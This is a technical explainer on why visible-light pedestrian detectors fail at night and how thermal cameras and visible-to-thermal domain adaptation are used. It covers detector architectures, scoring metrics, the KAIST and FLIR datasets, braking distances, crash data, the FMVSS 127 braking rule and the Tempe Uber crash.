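# Pedestrian detection at night: why visible-light detectors fail, and adversarial adaptation between visible and thermal images

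## Pedestrian detectors, visible and thermal cameras, and how detection is scored

Pedestrian detection means finding every person in a camera image and drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one. Cars use it to warn the driver or to brake, and robots and surveillance systems use it too. Most current detectors are neural networks trained on images in which human annotators have drawn the boxes. Most of those images were taken in colour and in daylight, and detectors trained on them miss more people after dark, when many pedestrian deaths occur.

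A thermal camera forms its image from the heat that objects give off, so it needs no external light. Few labelled thermal images exist, so researchers try to transfer what a detector has learned from labelled colour images to unlabelled thermal ones. In one common method, called adversarial adaptation, a second network predicts which kind of camera an image came from, and researchers train the detector until those predictions are no better than chance. To understand this method or judge claims about it, a reader needs to know how a detector works, what the two cameras record and what the published scores measure.

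### How a detector works

Much of the work on adaptation builds on *Faster R-CNN*, a two-stage detector that Ren, He and colleagues introduced in 2015. The first stage picks out regions that might contain an object, and the second decides what each region contains.

The image first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that slide small learned filters across it. The output is a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a long list of numbers describing the patch of image around it. Ren and colleagues rescaled each image so that its shorter side measured 600 pixels, and one step on their feature map corresponded to 16 pixels in the rescaled image. At that spacing, an image of 1000 × 600 pixels becomes a grid of about 60 × 40 cells.

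A small network, the region proposal network, then slides over the grid. At every cell it starts from nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes roughly 20,000 anchors for the whole image. For each anchor it outputs a score for how likely the box is to hold an object of any kind, and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit that object:

$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a}, \quad t_y = \frac{y - y_a}{h_a}, \quad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a}, \quad t_h = \log\frac{h}{h_a}$$

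Here $x, y, w, h$ are the centre, width and height of the fitted box, and the subscript $a$ marks the anchor's values. Many fitted boxes cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the repeats by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeating this with the next highest-scoring box that remains. About 2,000 proposals are left, and Ren and colleagues passed the 300 highest-scoring ones to the second stage at test time. That stage takes the piece of feature map under each proposal, resamples it to a fixed size, and outputs a probability for each class and a final correction to the box.

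The coarse grid matters particularly for pedestrians. A person 45 pixels tall in an image 512 pixels high is about 53 pixels tall after rescaling. That is little more than three cells of the feature map, and all the detector's information about the person has to fit in them.

Training needs boxes drawn by hand. An anchor counts as positive if it overlaps a hand-drawn box by more than 0.7 (on the overlap measure defined below) or is the best match for that box, and as negative if it overlaps every such box by less than 0.3. The rest play no part. The region proposal network then minimises

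$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i C(p_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_i y_i\, B(t_i, g_i)$$

where $C$ is the penalty for a wrong score and $B$ the penalty for a badly placed box. For anchor $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of an object, $y_i$ is 1 if the anchor is positive and 0 if it is negative, $t_i$ holds the four predicted box numbers and $g_i$ the correct ones. $M$ and $K$ put the two sums on a comparable scale, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Both $y_i$ and $g_i$ come from human labels. An unlabelled thermal image supplies neither, so this loss has nothing to work on there, and an adaptation method has to find some other training signal.

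One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (2015), usually shortened to YOLO, divides the image into a grid, and each cell directly predicts a few boxes, a confidence for each, and a set of class probabilities, all in one pass. The gain is speed: the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) gives 45 frames per second for the original YOLO, while Faster R-CNN with its larger backbone managed 5. (Both figures come from old hardware, and the ratio says more than the values.)

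Transformer detectors also work without anchors. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, by Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), introduced DETR, the first well-known one. DETR outputs a fixed number of predictions, and training matches each hand-drawn box to exactly one of them, so the network learns to avoid duplicate predictions and needs no suppression step. Carion and colleagues found that it detected large objects better than Faster R-CNN but small ones worse, which is a drawback for a car that must detect people far ahead. *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) reviews later changes that address this weakness and DETR's slow training.

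### What the two cameras record

A visible image is an ordinary colour (RGB) image. Each pixel records the red, green and blue light that reached it. Nearly all of that light came from the sun, street lamps or headlights and reflected off the scene, so the camera receives less light from a pedestrian who is poorly lit.

A thermal image records long-wave infrared radiation, at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres, which objects emit because they are warm. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection*, put the human body's radiation at 9.3 micrometres. They write that people stand out at night because the air cools while the body keeps its temperature. In the daytime, strong sun warms the background and clutters the image. Some night-vision cameras instead record near-infrared radiation, at 0.75 to 1.3 micrometres. Like visible light, this is reflected, usually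 from a lamp on the car, and headlights and traffic signals interfere with it more than with long-wave infrared.

Thermal sensors tend to have fewer pixels than colour sensors. Hwang and colleagues mounted a 640 × 480 colour camera beside a 320 × 256 thermal one, which has about a quarter as many pixels. More recent thermal cameras have higher resolution, such as the 640 × 512 cameras in the recording rig that Maheshwari, Karhade and colleagues (2026) built for *AnyThermal*.

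Thermal cameras can deliver 16-bit readings in a single channel, but detectors built for colour photographs take three 8-bit channels, so the images have to be converted. Maheshwari and colleagues rescale each image between its lowest and highest readings, raise the local contrast, smooth the noise, and turn the grey result into three channels. Rescaling this way makes a pedestrian's brightness depend partly on what else is in the frame, because one very hot object widens the range and can push pedestrians towards grey. The detector's input may therefore differ between two sets of thermal images even when the same model of camera recorded both.

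### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a hand-drawn box closely enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Pedestrian benchmarks normally require an IoU of at least 0.5. If both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the prediction is shifted 10 pixels sideways, they share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 15 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.45, so the prediction counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian as missed. Each hand-drawn box can match only one prediction, and matching starts with the most confident predictions.

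The *miss rate* is the share of labelled pedestrians that no prediction matches. *False positives per image* (FPPI) is the number of unmatched predictions divided by the number of images. Both depend on the confidence threshold a prediction must reach to count. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, so a single pair of values describes the detector at only one threshold.

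The *log-average miss rate* condenses the whole trade-off into one number. *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), in which Piotr Dollár and colleagues evaluated sixteen detectors on six datasets, refined the scoring scheme behind it. TU Delft, on the page for its EuroCity dataset, gives the formula, which in simpler notation is

$$\text{LAMR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{f}\ln m(f)\right)$$

where $f$ runs over nine false-alarm rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image, and $m(f)$ is the miss rate at the loosest threshold that keeps false alarms at or below $f$. Lower is better.

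Suppose a test set has 100 images and 20 pedestrians, and a detector does as follows.

| False positives per image, at most | False alarms allowed | Pedestrians missed | Miss rate | ln(miss rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 1 | 16 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| 0.018 | 1 | 16 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| 0.032 | 3 | 8 | 0.40 | −0.916 |
| 0.056 | 5 | 8 | 0.40 | −0.916 |
| 0.100 | 10 | 8 | 0.40 | −0.916 |
| 0.178 | 17 | 4 | 0.20 | −1.609 |
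| 0.316 | 31 | 4 | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| 0.562 | 56 | 2 | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| 1.000 | 100 | 2 | 0.10 | −2.303 |

The logarithms add up to −11.02. Dividing by nine gives −1.224, and exp(−1.224) is 0.294, so the log-average miss rate is 29.4%. The plain average of the same nine miss rates would be 37.8%. The two differ because averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, in which the same relative improvement counts equally at every setting. If this detector found one more pedestrian at the two strictest settings, its score would fall only from 29.4% to 29.0%, whereas one more at the two loosest settings would lower it to 25.2%. A good score can therefore depend heavily on settings at which the car raises a false alarm in every second image, so anyone choosing a detector for the road should ask for the whole curve. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) points out that the score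 also poorly reflects better placement of the boxes.

Work on general object detection, and much of the thermal literature, uses *mean average precision* (mAP) instead. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For example, if the images contain four people and a detector's four predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, recall rises by a quarter with each correct prediction, and precision at those three points is 1, 1 and 0.75. The area is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.19, or about 0.69. The mAP is the mean of average precision over all object classes, and higher is better. Some papers compute it at an IoU of 0.5, while others, such as Carion and colleagues, average over several thresholds, which gives lower values for the same detector.

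No formula converts mAP into log-average miss rate. Precision depends on how many pedestrians are present, so ten false alarms lower it far less on a crowded street than on an empty road. Drivers will tolerate only a limited number of false alarms in either setting, which is the argument for counting false alarms per image when scoring a detector for use in cars.

### The KAIST and FLIR datasets

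Hwang and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology built KAIST, one of two datasets that recur in this field. They put a colour camera and a thermal camera behind a beam splitter, a coated silicon wafer that lets thermal radiation through and reflects visible light, so that both cameras shared a line of sight. They mounted this rig on the roof of a car and drove through traffic by day and by night. The dataset contains 95,328 visible-thermal image pairs with 103,128 hand-drawn bounding boxes.

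Those boxes show only 1,182 different people, each in view for about 75 frames, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. The annotators looked at the visible and thermal images together, because a distant pedestrian at night rarely shows up in the visible one. Some labels on KAIST's night-time visible images therefore mark people whom nobody could have found in the visible image alone.

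Hwang and colleagues reported the first scores on KAIST, using an older detector built on hand-designed features. With colour images alone, its log-average miss rate was 81.1% by day and 90.2% by night. Adding the thermal channel lowered it to about 64% both by day and by night. Much better detectors have appeared since, but KAIST remains the standard test. In *Pedestrian detection in low-light conditions*, Ghari, Tourani and colleagues (2024) surveyed 130 papers and found that about 48% used it for evaluation.

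The second dataset comes from FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras. Its first release had more than 10,000 annotated thermal images from day and night, according to Vision Systems Design's *FLIR releases machine learning thermal dataset for advanced driver assistance systems* (2018). It also includes visible images, though Ghari and colleagues note that some of the pairs do not line up. A later, expanded version has images from the United States, England and France, according to SecurityInformed (2022). Teledyne FLIR, as the company is now called, lists 26,442 annotated frames for this version: 9,711 thermal images, 9,233 colour images and 7,498 video frames. The number of object categories also grew to 15. A detector's score on FLIR is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used for testing.

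These collections are small compared with colour datasets. COCO, the general-purpose dataset on which Carion and colleagues trained, has 118,000 labelled training images, and the Caltech pedestrian dataset has about 250,000 colour frames. One reason is that the internet is full of colour photographs, while no comparable store of thermal images exists, according to Maheshwari and colleagues (2026). Marnissi, Fradi and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised thermal-to-visible domain adaptation method for pedestrian detection*, mention two other reasons, the price of high-resolution thermal cameras and the time it takes to draw a box around every object in every image.

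### Source, target and the gap between them

A carmaker might have a large archive of labelled colour images from daytime test drives, then fit a thermal camera to its next model and record some night drives that nobody labels. The labelled colour images are the *source domain*, the thermal images are the *target domain*, and the difference between the two kinds of image is the *domain shift*. (The change from day to night within colour images is narrower and is called an *illumination shift*.) *Unsupervised domain adaptation* means training the detector on the labelled source images and the unlabelled target images together so that it works on the target.

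Colour and thermal images are *paired* if the two cameras recorded the same scene at the same instant and the images are registered to each other, as in KAIST. The carmaker's images are *unpaired*. Its colour images might show Munich in June and its thermal images Oslo in November, with no pedestrian in common.

Two reference detectors show how much adaptation has achieved. The *source-only* detector is trained on labelled source images and tested on target images without adaptation. The *oracle* is the same detector trained on labelled target images. Marnissi and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on KAIST's visible images and measured a log-average miss rate of 48.6% on visible images and 87.1% on thermal ones. KAIST's visible and thermal images show the same streets and people, so the extra misses come from the change of camera. The 48.6% is not an oracle score, because the target here is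 thermal images and that detector was trained and tested on visible ones.

With both references in hand, the share of the gap recovered is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{adapted} - \text{source-only}}{\text{oracle} - \text{source-only}}$$

The share works for both miss rate and mAP because the signs cancel. For example, if the source-only miss rate is 87.1% and, to use invented figures, an adapted detector reaches 50% and the oracle 30%, the share is 37.1 / 57.1, or 65%. If more careful training brings the oracle to 20%, the share drops to 55%, although the adapted detector hasn't changed. A weak oracle therefore makes the method look better, and if a paper reports no oracle, readers can't tell how much of the loss remains. An adapted detector can also beat the oracle when there are few labelled target images, because it has also trained on the source labels. The share is then above 100%.

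## What the car must detect at night: crashes, braking distances and vehicle tests

The log-average miss rate counts every missed pedestrian equally, but a car most needs to detect the people it is about to hit, and early enough to stop. The distance required is easy to calculate from the car's speed and brakes. It is harder to establish whether today's cars detect pedestrians from that far away after dark. The evidence comes from crash records, track tests and a few official investigations.

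### Pedestrian deaths after dark

About 7,300 pedestrians died on American roads in 2021, nearly 80% more than in 2009, and three-quarters of such deaths happen at night. These figures appear in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The total was nearly the same in 2023, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, counted 7,314 deaths.

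Night-time conditions range from lit city streets to unlit country roads. Dark, unlit roads accounted for about 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States in 2020, but only 14% of pedestrian crashes of all severities, so a pedestrian crash on such a road was about 3.5 times as likely to be fatal as one elsewhere. Darkness is probably only part of the reason, since traffic also tends to be faster on unlit roads. The same figures suggest that roughly half of night-time pedestrian deaths happen where there is some lighting and an ordinary camera receives more light.

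### How far ahead the car must detect a person

A car travels some distance at full speed between first detecting a person and starting to brake, and then some more while braking. The total is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay and $a$ the deceleration. Take a car at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and hard braking on a dry road at 7 m/s². It covers 9 m before the brakes act and another 23 m before it stops, about 32 m in all.

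The Swedish insurer Folksam says that a driver on dipped headlights first sees a pedestrian in dark clothes at 20 to 30 m. A car that first detected the pedestrian at that distance would still hit them, even though it reacts faster than most people can. It would hit them at about 11 mph if it detected them at 30 m, 22 mph at 25 m and 29 mph at 20 m, so a few metres of detection range can make the difference between a bruise and a death.

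| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Height of a person in the image at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 6 m | 9 m | 15 m | 80 pixels |
| 30 mph | 7 m | 13 m | 20 m | 60 pixels |
| 40 mph | 9 m | 23 m | 32 m | 37 pixels |
| 45 mph | 10 m | 29 m | 39 m | 30 pixels |
| 50 mph | 11 m | 36 m | 47 m | 25 pixels |

The last column gives the height in pixels of a person at that distance, assuming the person is 1.7 m tall and the thermal camera has 640 × 512 pixels and a lens that covers 50 degrees from side to side. With that lens, the height in pixels is 686 times the person's height divided by their distance. At 40 mph the detector has to find someone 37 pixels tall, smaller than the 45-pixel person who filled little more than three cells of Faster R-CNN's feature map. Not all benchmarks count people this small. A lens with a narrower view would make the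 same person larger in the image, but the camera would miss people at the sides of the road.

These figures assume a dry road and a system that reacts quickly. If a wet surface cuts the deceleration to 5 m/s², the total at 40 mph rises from 32 to 41 m. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 1.8 m at that speed. The delay includes the camera's exposure, the network's computation, any check that the detection persists over several frames, and the build-up of pressure in the brakes.

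The system can't skip the check and brake at once, because it would brake for too many false alarms. Even the strictest of the nine settings used in the log-average miss rate allows 0.01 false positives per image, or 1,080 an hour at 30 images a second. Many of these would last only a frame or two, so the system can discard most of them by waiting until a detection appears in several frames. At 40 mph, the car travels 0.6 m for each frame it waits.

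Braking when nothing is in the way is dangerous. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports complaints from truck drivers whose brakes reacted to guardrails on a bend or to the shadow of an overpass. NHTSA has been investigating false braking on certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane.

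Crossing pedestrians make the decision harder still. At 40 mph the car would reach a point 32 m ahead in 1.8 seconds, and someone walking at 5 km/h covers 2.5 m in that time. So when the car must detect a pedestrian who will end up in front of the middle of its bonnet, that person is still about 1.6 m outside the path of a car of ordinary width. Many people stand that close to traffic with no intention of stepping out. The car has to detect them all and then predict which one will walk into its path, which a good detector alone cannot do.

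### What crash records show

Many cars already brake automatically for pedestrians, using cameras, radar or both. The best-known study of how well this works on real roads is *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022). Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, took car models on which pedestrian braking was an optional extra and compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without it. Comparing cars of the same model reduces the effect of differences in size, bonnet shape or headlamp design.

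She did this in two ways. The first was to compare the number of pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. The second, called quasi-induced exposure, requires no record of how much people drive because it uses a type of crash that the system cannot affect as a stand-in for time on the road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars without the system have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 of these unrelated crashes, and cars with it have 73. The system then appears to have prevented 27% of pedestrian crashes.

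According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), cars with such a system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes across all light conditions than cars without one, and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes that caused an injury. The reduction in pedestrian crashes was 32% in daylight and 33% in the dark with some lighting. On unlit roads at night, IIHS found no difference between cars with and without the system.

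In these records, automatic braking showed no benefit where there was no street lighting, and the time of day alone made little difference. The common summary, "automatic braking does not work at night", leaves out the 33% benefit under street lighting. A daytime detector may therefore need only modest help where there is enough light after dark, while a camera that needs no light has most to offer on unlit roads.

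Speed may also explain some of the missing benefit on unlit roads. Streetsblog USA (2022) reports that Cicchino also found no reduction on roads with speed limits above 50 mph, and these may often be the same roads. According to the table above, a car travelling at 50 mph must detect a pedestrian 47 m away, by day or by night. Buyers who pay for a safety option may also drive differently from buyers who don't, though this could hardly explain why the benefit vanishes on unlit roads in particular.

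Track tests can separate the effects of lighting and speed because the testers choose the speed. IIHS ran such tests on eight cars alongside the crash study. According to Streetsblog USA, good headlights did not make up for poor street lighting. Cars with radar were no better at identifying pedestrians than cars with cameras alone, even though radar does not need light. While developing its night-time rating, IIHS also saw performance fall substantially in the dark. So lighting has its own effect, however much of the crash result speed explains.

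### Three cars and a reflective jacket

Reflective clothing would help cars detect pedestrians at night if lack of light were the only problem. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2024), by David Kidd and Watson Spivey of IIHS, tested this with a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road. The researchers varied the lighting over the crossing and the mannequin's clothing, from plain black to black with retroreflective material, which sends light back towards the headlamps.

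IIHS publicised the results in January 2025 in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*. The tests used lighting levels of zero, 10 lux and the federally recommended 20 lux (Zino, *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*). Across all conditions, the CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of runs and the CX-5 in 88%, while the Forester hit it in only one run. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all when the mannequin wore reflective strips.

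Road workers wear such strips so that drivers will notice them, and human drivers do. The experiment shows, however, that making a person brighter to the human eye may not make the car more likely to brake. One possible reason is that, when headlamps light the strips, the camera records them brightly but captures little of the body between them, a pattern that is rare in the images of ordinary clothes used to train the detector. The experiment does not establish this explanation.

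The Subaru Forester's braking system uses a pair of forward-facing visible-light cameras, and at 25 mph the car nearly always stopped. Visible-light cameras can therefore be enough at that speed. This result shouldn't be extended to 40 mph, where the stopping distance is more than twice as long and the person appears less than half as tall in the image when the system must decide whether to brake. Three cars are also too few to support a general claim about stereo cameras.

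None of this measures a pedestrian detector directly. The detector's output goes through a tracker that links its boxes from frame to frame, a prediction of where the person will be, and a rule for when to brake. The car may also use radar. If a car drives into a mannequin, it may have failed to detect it, or it may have detected it and waited too long for confirmation, and a tester can't tell which from outside the car. *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, from 4activeSystems, which supplied the test targets, describes how the German motoring club ADAC tested new cars in artificial heavy rain and dense fog inside a weather hall. A hall like this makes visibility repeatable, but the tester still observes only whether and when the car brakes.

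To judge the detector, an engineer needs a log of its bounding boxes, their confidence scores and the distance at which it first detected each person. The whole-car test then shows whether those detections came soon enough to be useful.

### The American braking rule

Governments have begun to require this by law. Congress instructed the Department of Transportation in 2021 to set minimum standards for crash avoidance, and NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. It requires all new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds to brake automatically, including for pedestrians. Cars must brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

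The tests are stricter than the general requirement because the car must not touch the mannequin. Three of the pedestrian scenarios take place in darkness, with no more than 0.2 lux of ambient light, roughly that of a full moon. The car must pass each one with its lower beams on and again with its upper beams on.

| Night scenario | Highest test speed | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right | 60 km/h (37 mph) | 28 m |
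| Adult stands in the car's path | 55 km/h (34 mph) | 24 m |
| Adult walks ahead, in the same direction as the car | 65 km/h (40 mph) | 28 m |

The distances in the last column come from the earlier formula and are not part of the rule. They assume the same delay and braking, and use the car's closing speed on the mannequin. All three fall within the 20 to 30 m that Folksam gives for a driver on dipped beam. In effect, the rule requires the car to detect a person at about the range where an attentive driver would first notice one, and then to react faster than the driver could. A visible-light system can conceivably do this, but with little distance to spare.

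The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the rule. NHTSA amended the rule that November to clarify the warning signals and correct an error in the obstructed-pedestrian test, but it denied the other requests. On January 17, 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold six weeks later at the government's request.

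Much of the industry's case against the rule concerns avoiding other vehicles rather than pedestrians. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French, says that the Alliance considers the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph unrealistic and called the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology. Its president, John Bozzella, predicts that cars built to the standard will brake unpredictably. This is the same false-alarm problem. A manufacturer can pass more of the tests by lowering the threshold for braking, but its cars would then stop needlessly more often.

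NHTSA has since partly conceded to the manufacturers. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, dated November 24, 2026, it proposed moving the compliance date for major carmakers from September 1, 2029, to September 1, 2031. Small-volume manufacturers would have until September 2032. The agency proposed the delay because its preliminary tests of model-year 2025 cars showed that current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking.

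NHTSA has proposed moving major carmakers' deadline from 2029 to 2031, but the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after it appears in the Federal Register. The word "extends" in the headline is therefore premature, as is Land Line's statement that major carmakers "now have" until 2031. A supplier planning a sensor for the 2030 model year cannot yet count on the extra time.

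Safety groups oppose the delay. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which considers it unnecessary. The group also finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The two sides disagree more about the deadline's effect than about the technology. NHTSA fears that manufacturers could be left with cars they aren't allowed to sell, while its critics worry that manufacturers will have less reason to improve night performance if the deadline keeps moving.

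Buyers will also wait longer for official comparisons, because NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed an update to the program, which rates the safety of new cars. The agency had planned to introduce the update from model year 2026.

### What Euro NCAP tests

Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards new cars up to five stars, has included pedestrian tests in the dark since 2018. Before 2026, an adult mannequin crossed the car's path or walked along the road ahead of it, and the car approached at up to 60 km/h in the braking tests. The current procedure is Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which came into use in January 2026 and reached version 1.2 in July.

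A car that does badly in Euro NCAP's tests loses points but can still go on sale, whereas a manufacturer may not sell a car in the United States that fails to meet a federal standard. Unlike a minimum standard, points give manufacturers a reason to improve a system that already passes. Euro NCAP changes its tests, so star ratings from different years are not comparable, and readers can learn little about night detection from "five stars" without the year and the pedestrian score.

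### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, with a human operator behind the wheel. It was dark and Herzberg was wearing dark clothes, so the crash became a standard example of a machine failing to detect a pedestrian at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, gave a different account in its 2019 report.

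The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, first by radar and then by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Neither depends on daylight. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, so she was about 110 m away when it detected her, nearly three times the stopping distance from the earlier formula at that speed.

After that, the system classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the class changed, the system discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road. For some classes, it assumed that the object was standing still. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

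The system predicted an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, to avoid braking hard on false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard when doing so could no longer prevent a crash. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

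The operator had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

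A thermal camera might have helped the system recognise her as a person, but it would have added little to the distance at which the car first detected something. The one-second pause also reflects the problem of false alarms, because Uber's engineers did not trust their detections enough to brake on them. Designers of an adapted thermal detector with many false positives would be tempted to add a similar pause.

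Later investigations concern poor visibility more directly. In October 2024 NHTSA opened one into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving system was in use and visibility was reduced. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. NHTSA listed the conditions as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, not ordinary darkness. Earlier that year it had begun another investigation after two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars, using Ford's hands-free system BlueCruise, hit stationary vehicles on highways at night and killed three people. Opening an investigation is not a finding of fault. A sensor chosen to detect warm bodies must also detect stationary vehicles, including parked cars whose engines have gone cold.

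### Cars with thermal cameras

Thermal cameras have long been available in cars, mostly expensive ones. Cadillac offered one on the DeVille in model year 2000, and BMW, Audi and Mercedes-Benz later sold their own versions as options. These systems show the driver a heat image on a screen, and newer ones also highlight pedestrians and warn of them. They have mainly been used to help the driver notice people. A detector that triggers the brakes must produce far fewer false alarms than one that draws a frame on a display.

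Some car systems sold as "night vision" use near-infrared cameras rather than thermal ones, and a detector trained on thermal images cannot be expected to work on near-infrared images. Manufacturers also add and drop the option between model years, so only the specification of a particular car reliably shows whether it has night vision and which kind of camera it uses.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its vehicles carry long-wave infrared cameras alongside lidar, radar and ordinary cameras. In January 2024, the parts supplier Valeo and Teledyne FLIR announced that they would jointly develop thermal cameras for driver-assistance systems, and said an unnamed large carmaker had already placed a contract. All three companies have a commercial interest in these claims, and they don't say in these statements how many more pedestrians the thermal cameras detect.

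Manufacturers who do fit thermal cameras for braking will have a practical problem with the tests described above. A mannequin that has stood on a cold track all evening is about as warm as the track, so a thermal detector may miss it even though it would have found a living person in the same place. For a fair result, testers have to heat the mannequin and decide how warm a clothed person's face, hands and coat should be on a winter night.

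## Finding out why a visible-light detector misses pedestrians in the dark

A thermal camera adds cost and needs its own training data, so it makes sense to first find out why the visible-light camera fails at night. There are two main causes. The camera may have recorded too little light to separate the person from the background, in which case retraining won't help. Or the person may be visible in the image but look too different from the daylight pedestrians in the training set, which retraining can fix without new hardware. The two often occur together, and an engineer can't reliably tell them apart by looking at the missed pedestrians. Training the same detector on day images and on night images, then comparing the scores, gives an estimate of how much each cause contributes.

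### What the camera fails to record

Light arrives as separate photons, at random moments. A pixel that receives $n$ photons on average will vary by about $\sqrt{n}$ from one exposure to the next, which is called photon noise. The sensor's electronics add read noise, $r$, a random error whose size does not depend on the amount of light. If a pedestrian's coat is darker than the background by a fraction $c$, the difference between them, measured against the noise in one pixel, is

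$$\frac{c\,n}{\sqrt{n + r^2}}$$

Suppose the coat is 10% darker than the background and the read noise is 3 electrons. (The sensor turns each photon it counts into one electron, so the two units are interchangeable here.)

| Photons per pixel | Difference | Noise | Ratio in one pixel | Ratio averaged over 3 × 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 160 | 40.1 | 4.0 | 12 |
| 400 | 40 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
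| 100 | 10 | 10.4 | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

With 1,600 photons per pixel, the coat stands out in every pixel. With 16, the difference between the coat and the background is about a third of the noise, so a single pixel is almost useless. Averaging neighbouring pixels helps, because the ratio of difference to noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels averaged. At 16 photons per pixel, a person who covers 500 pixels still differs from the background by about seven times the noise, but a leg three pixels wide does not stand out. The image may then contain a faint upright shape with no visible head or limbs, which could just as well be a bin or a bush.

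Headlights produce this kind of decline over distance. The light reaching a pedestrian drops with the square of the distance from the lamps. If headlights are the only light, a pixel on the coat that receives 1,600 photons at 10 m receives 400 at 20 m and 100 at 40 m. Dipped beams also point downwards, which leaves a distant person's head and chest darker than this rule predicts.

A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. In EuroCity Persons, a large European dataset of street images, a person 25 m away is about 100 pixels tall. With that camera and an exposure of 30 milliseconds, someone crossing the road at 5 km/h at that distance moves 2 or 3 pixels. If the car is turning at 10 degrees per second, the whole image shifts about 8 pixels, more than a quarter of the person's width.

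Glare can hide a pedestrian even if plenty of light reaches the camera. Light from an oncoming headlamp scatters inside the lens and adds photons to the pedestrian's pixels. In the 100-photon row of the table, 1,600 stray photons would raise the noise from 10 to 41 and leave the difference at 10, so the ratio would fall from 0.96 to 0.24. The noise would remain even after software subtracted the average haze.

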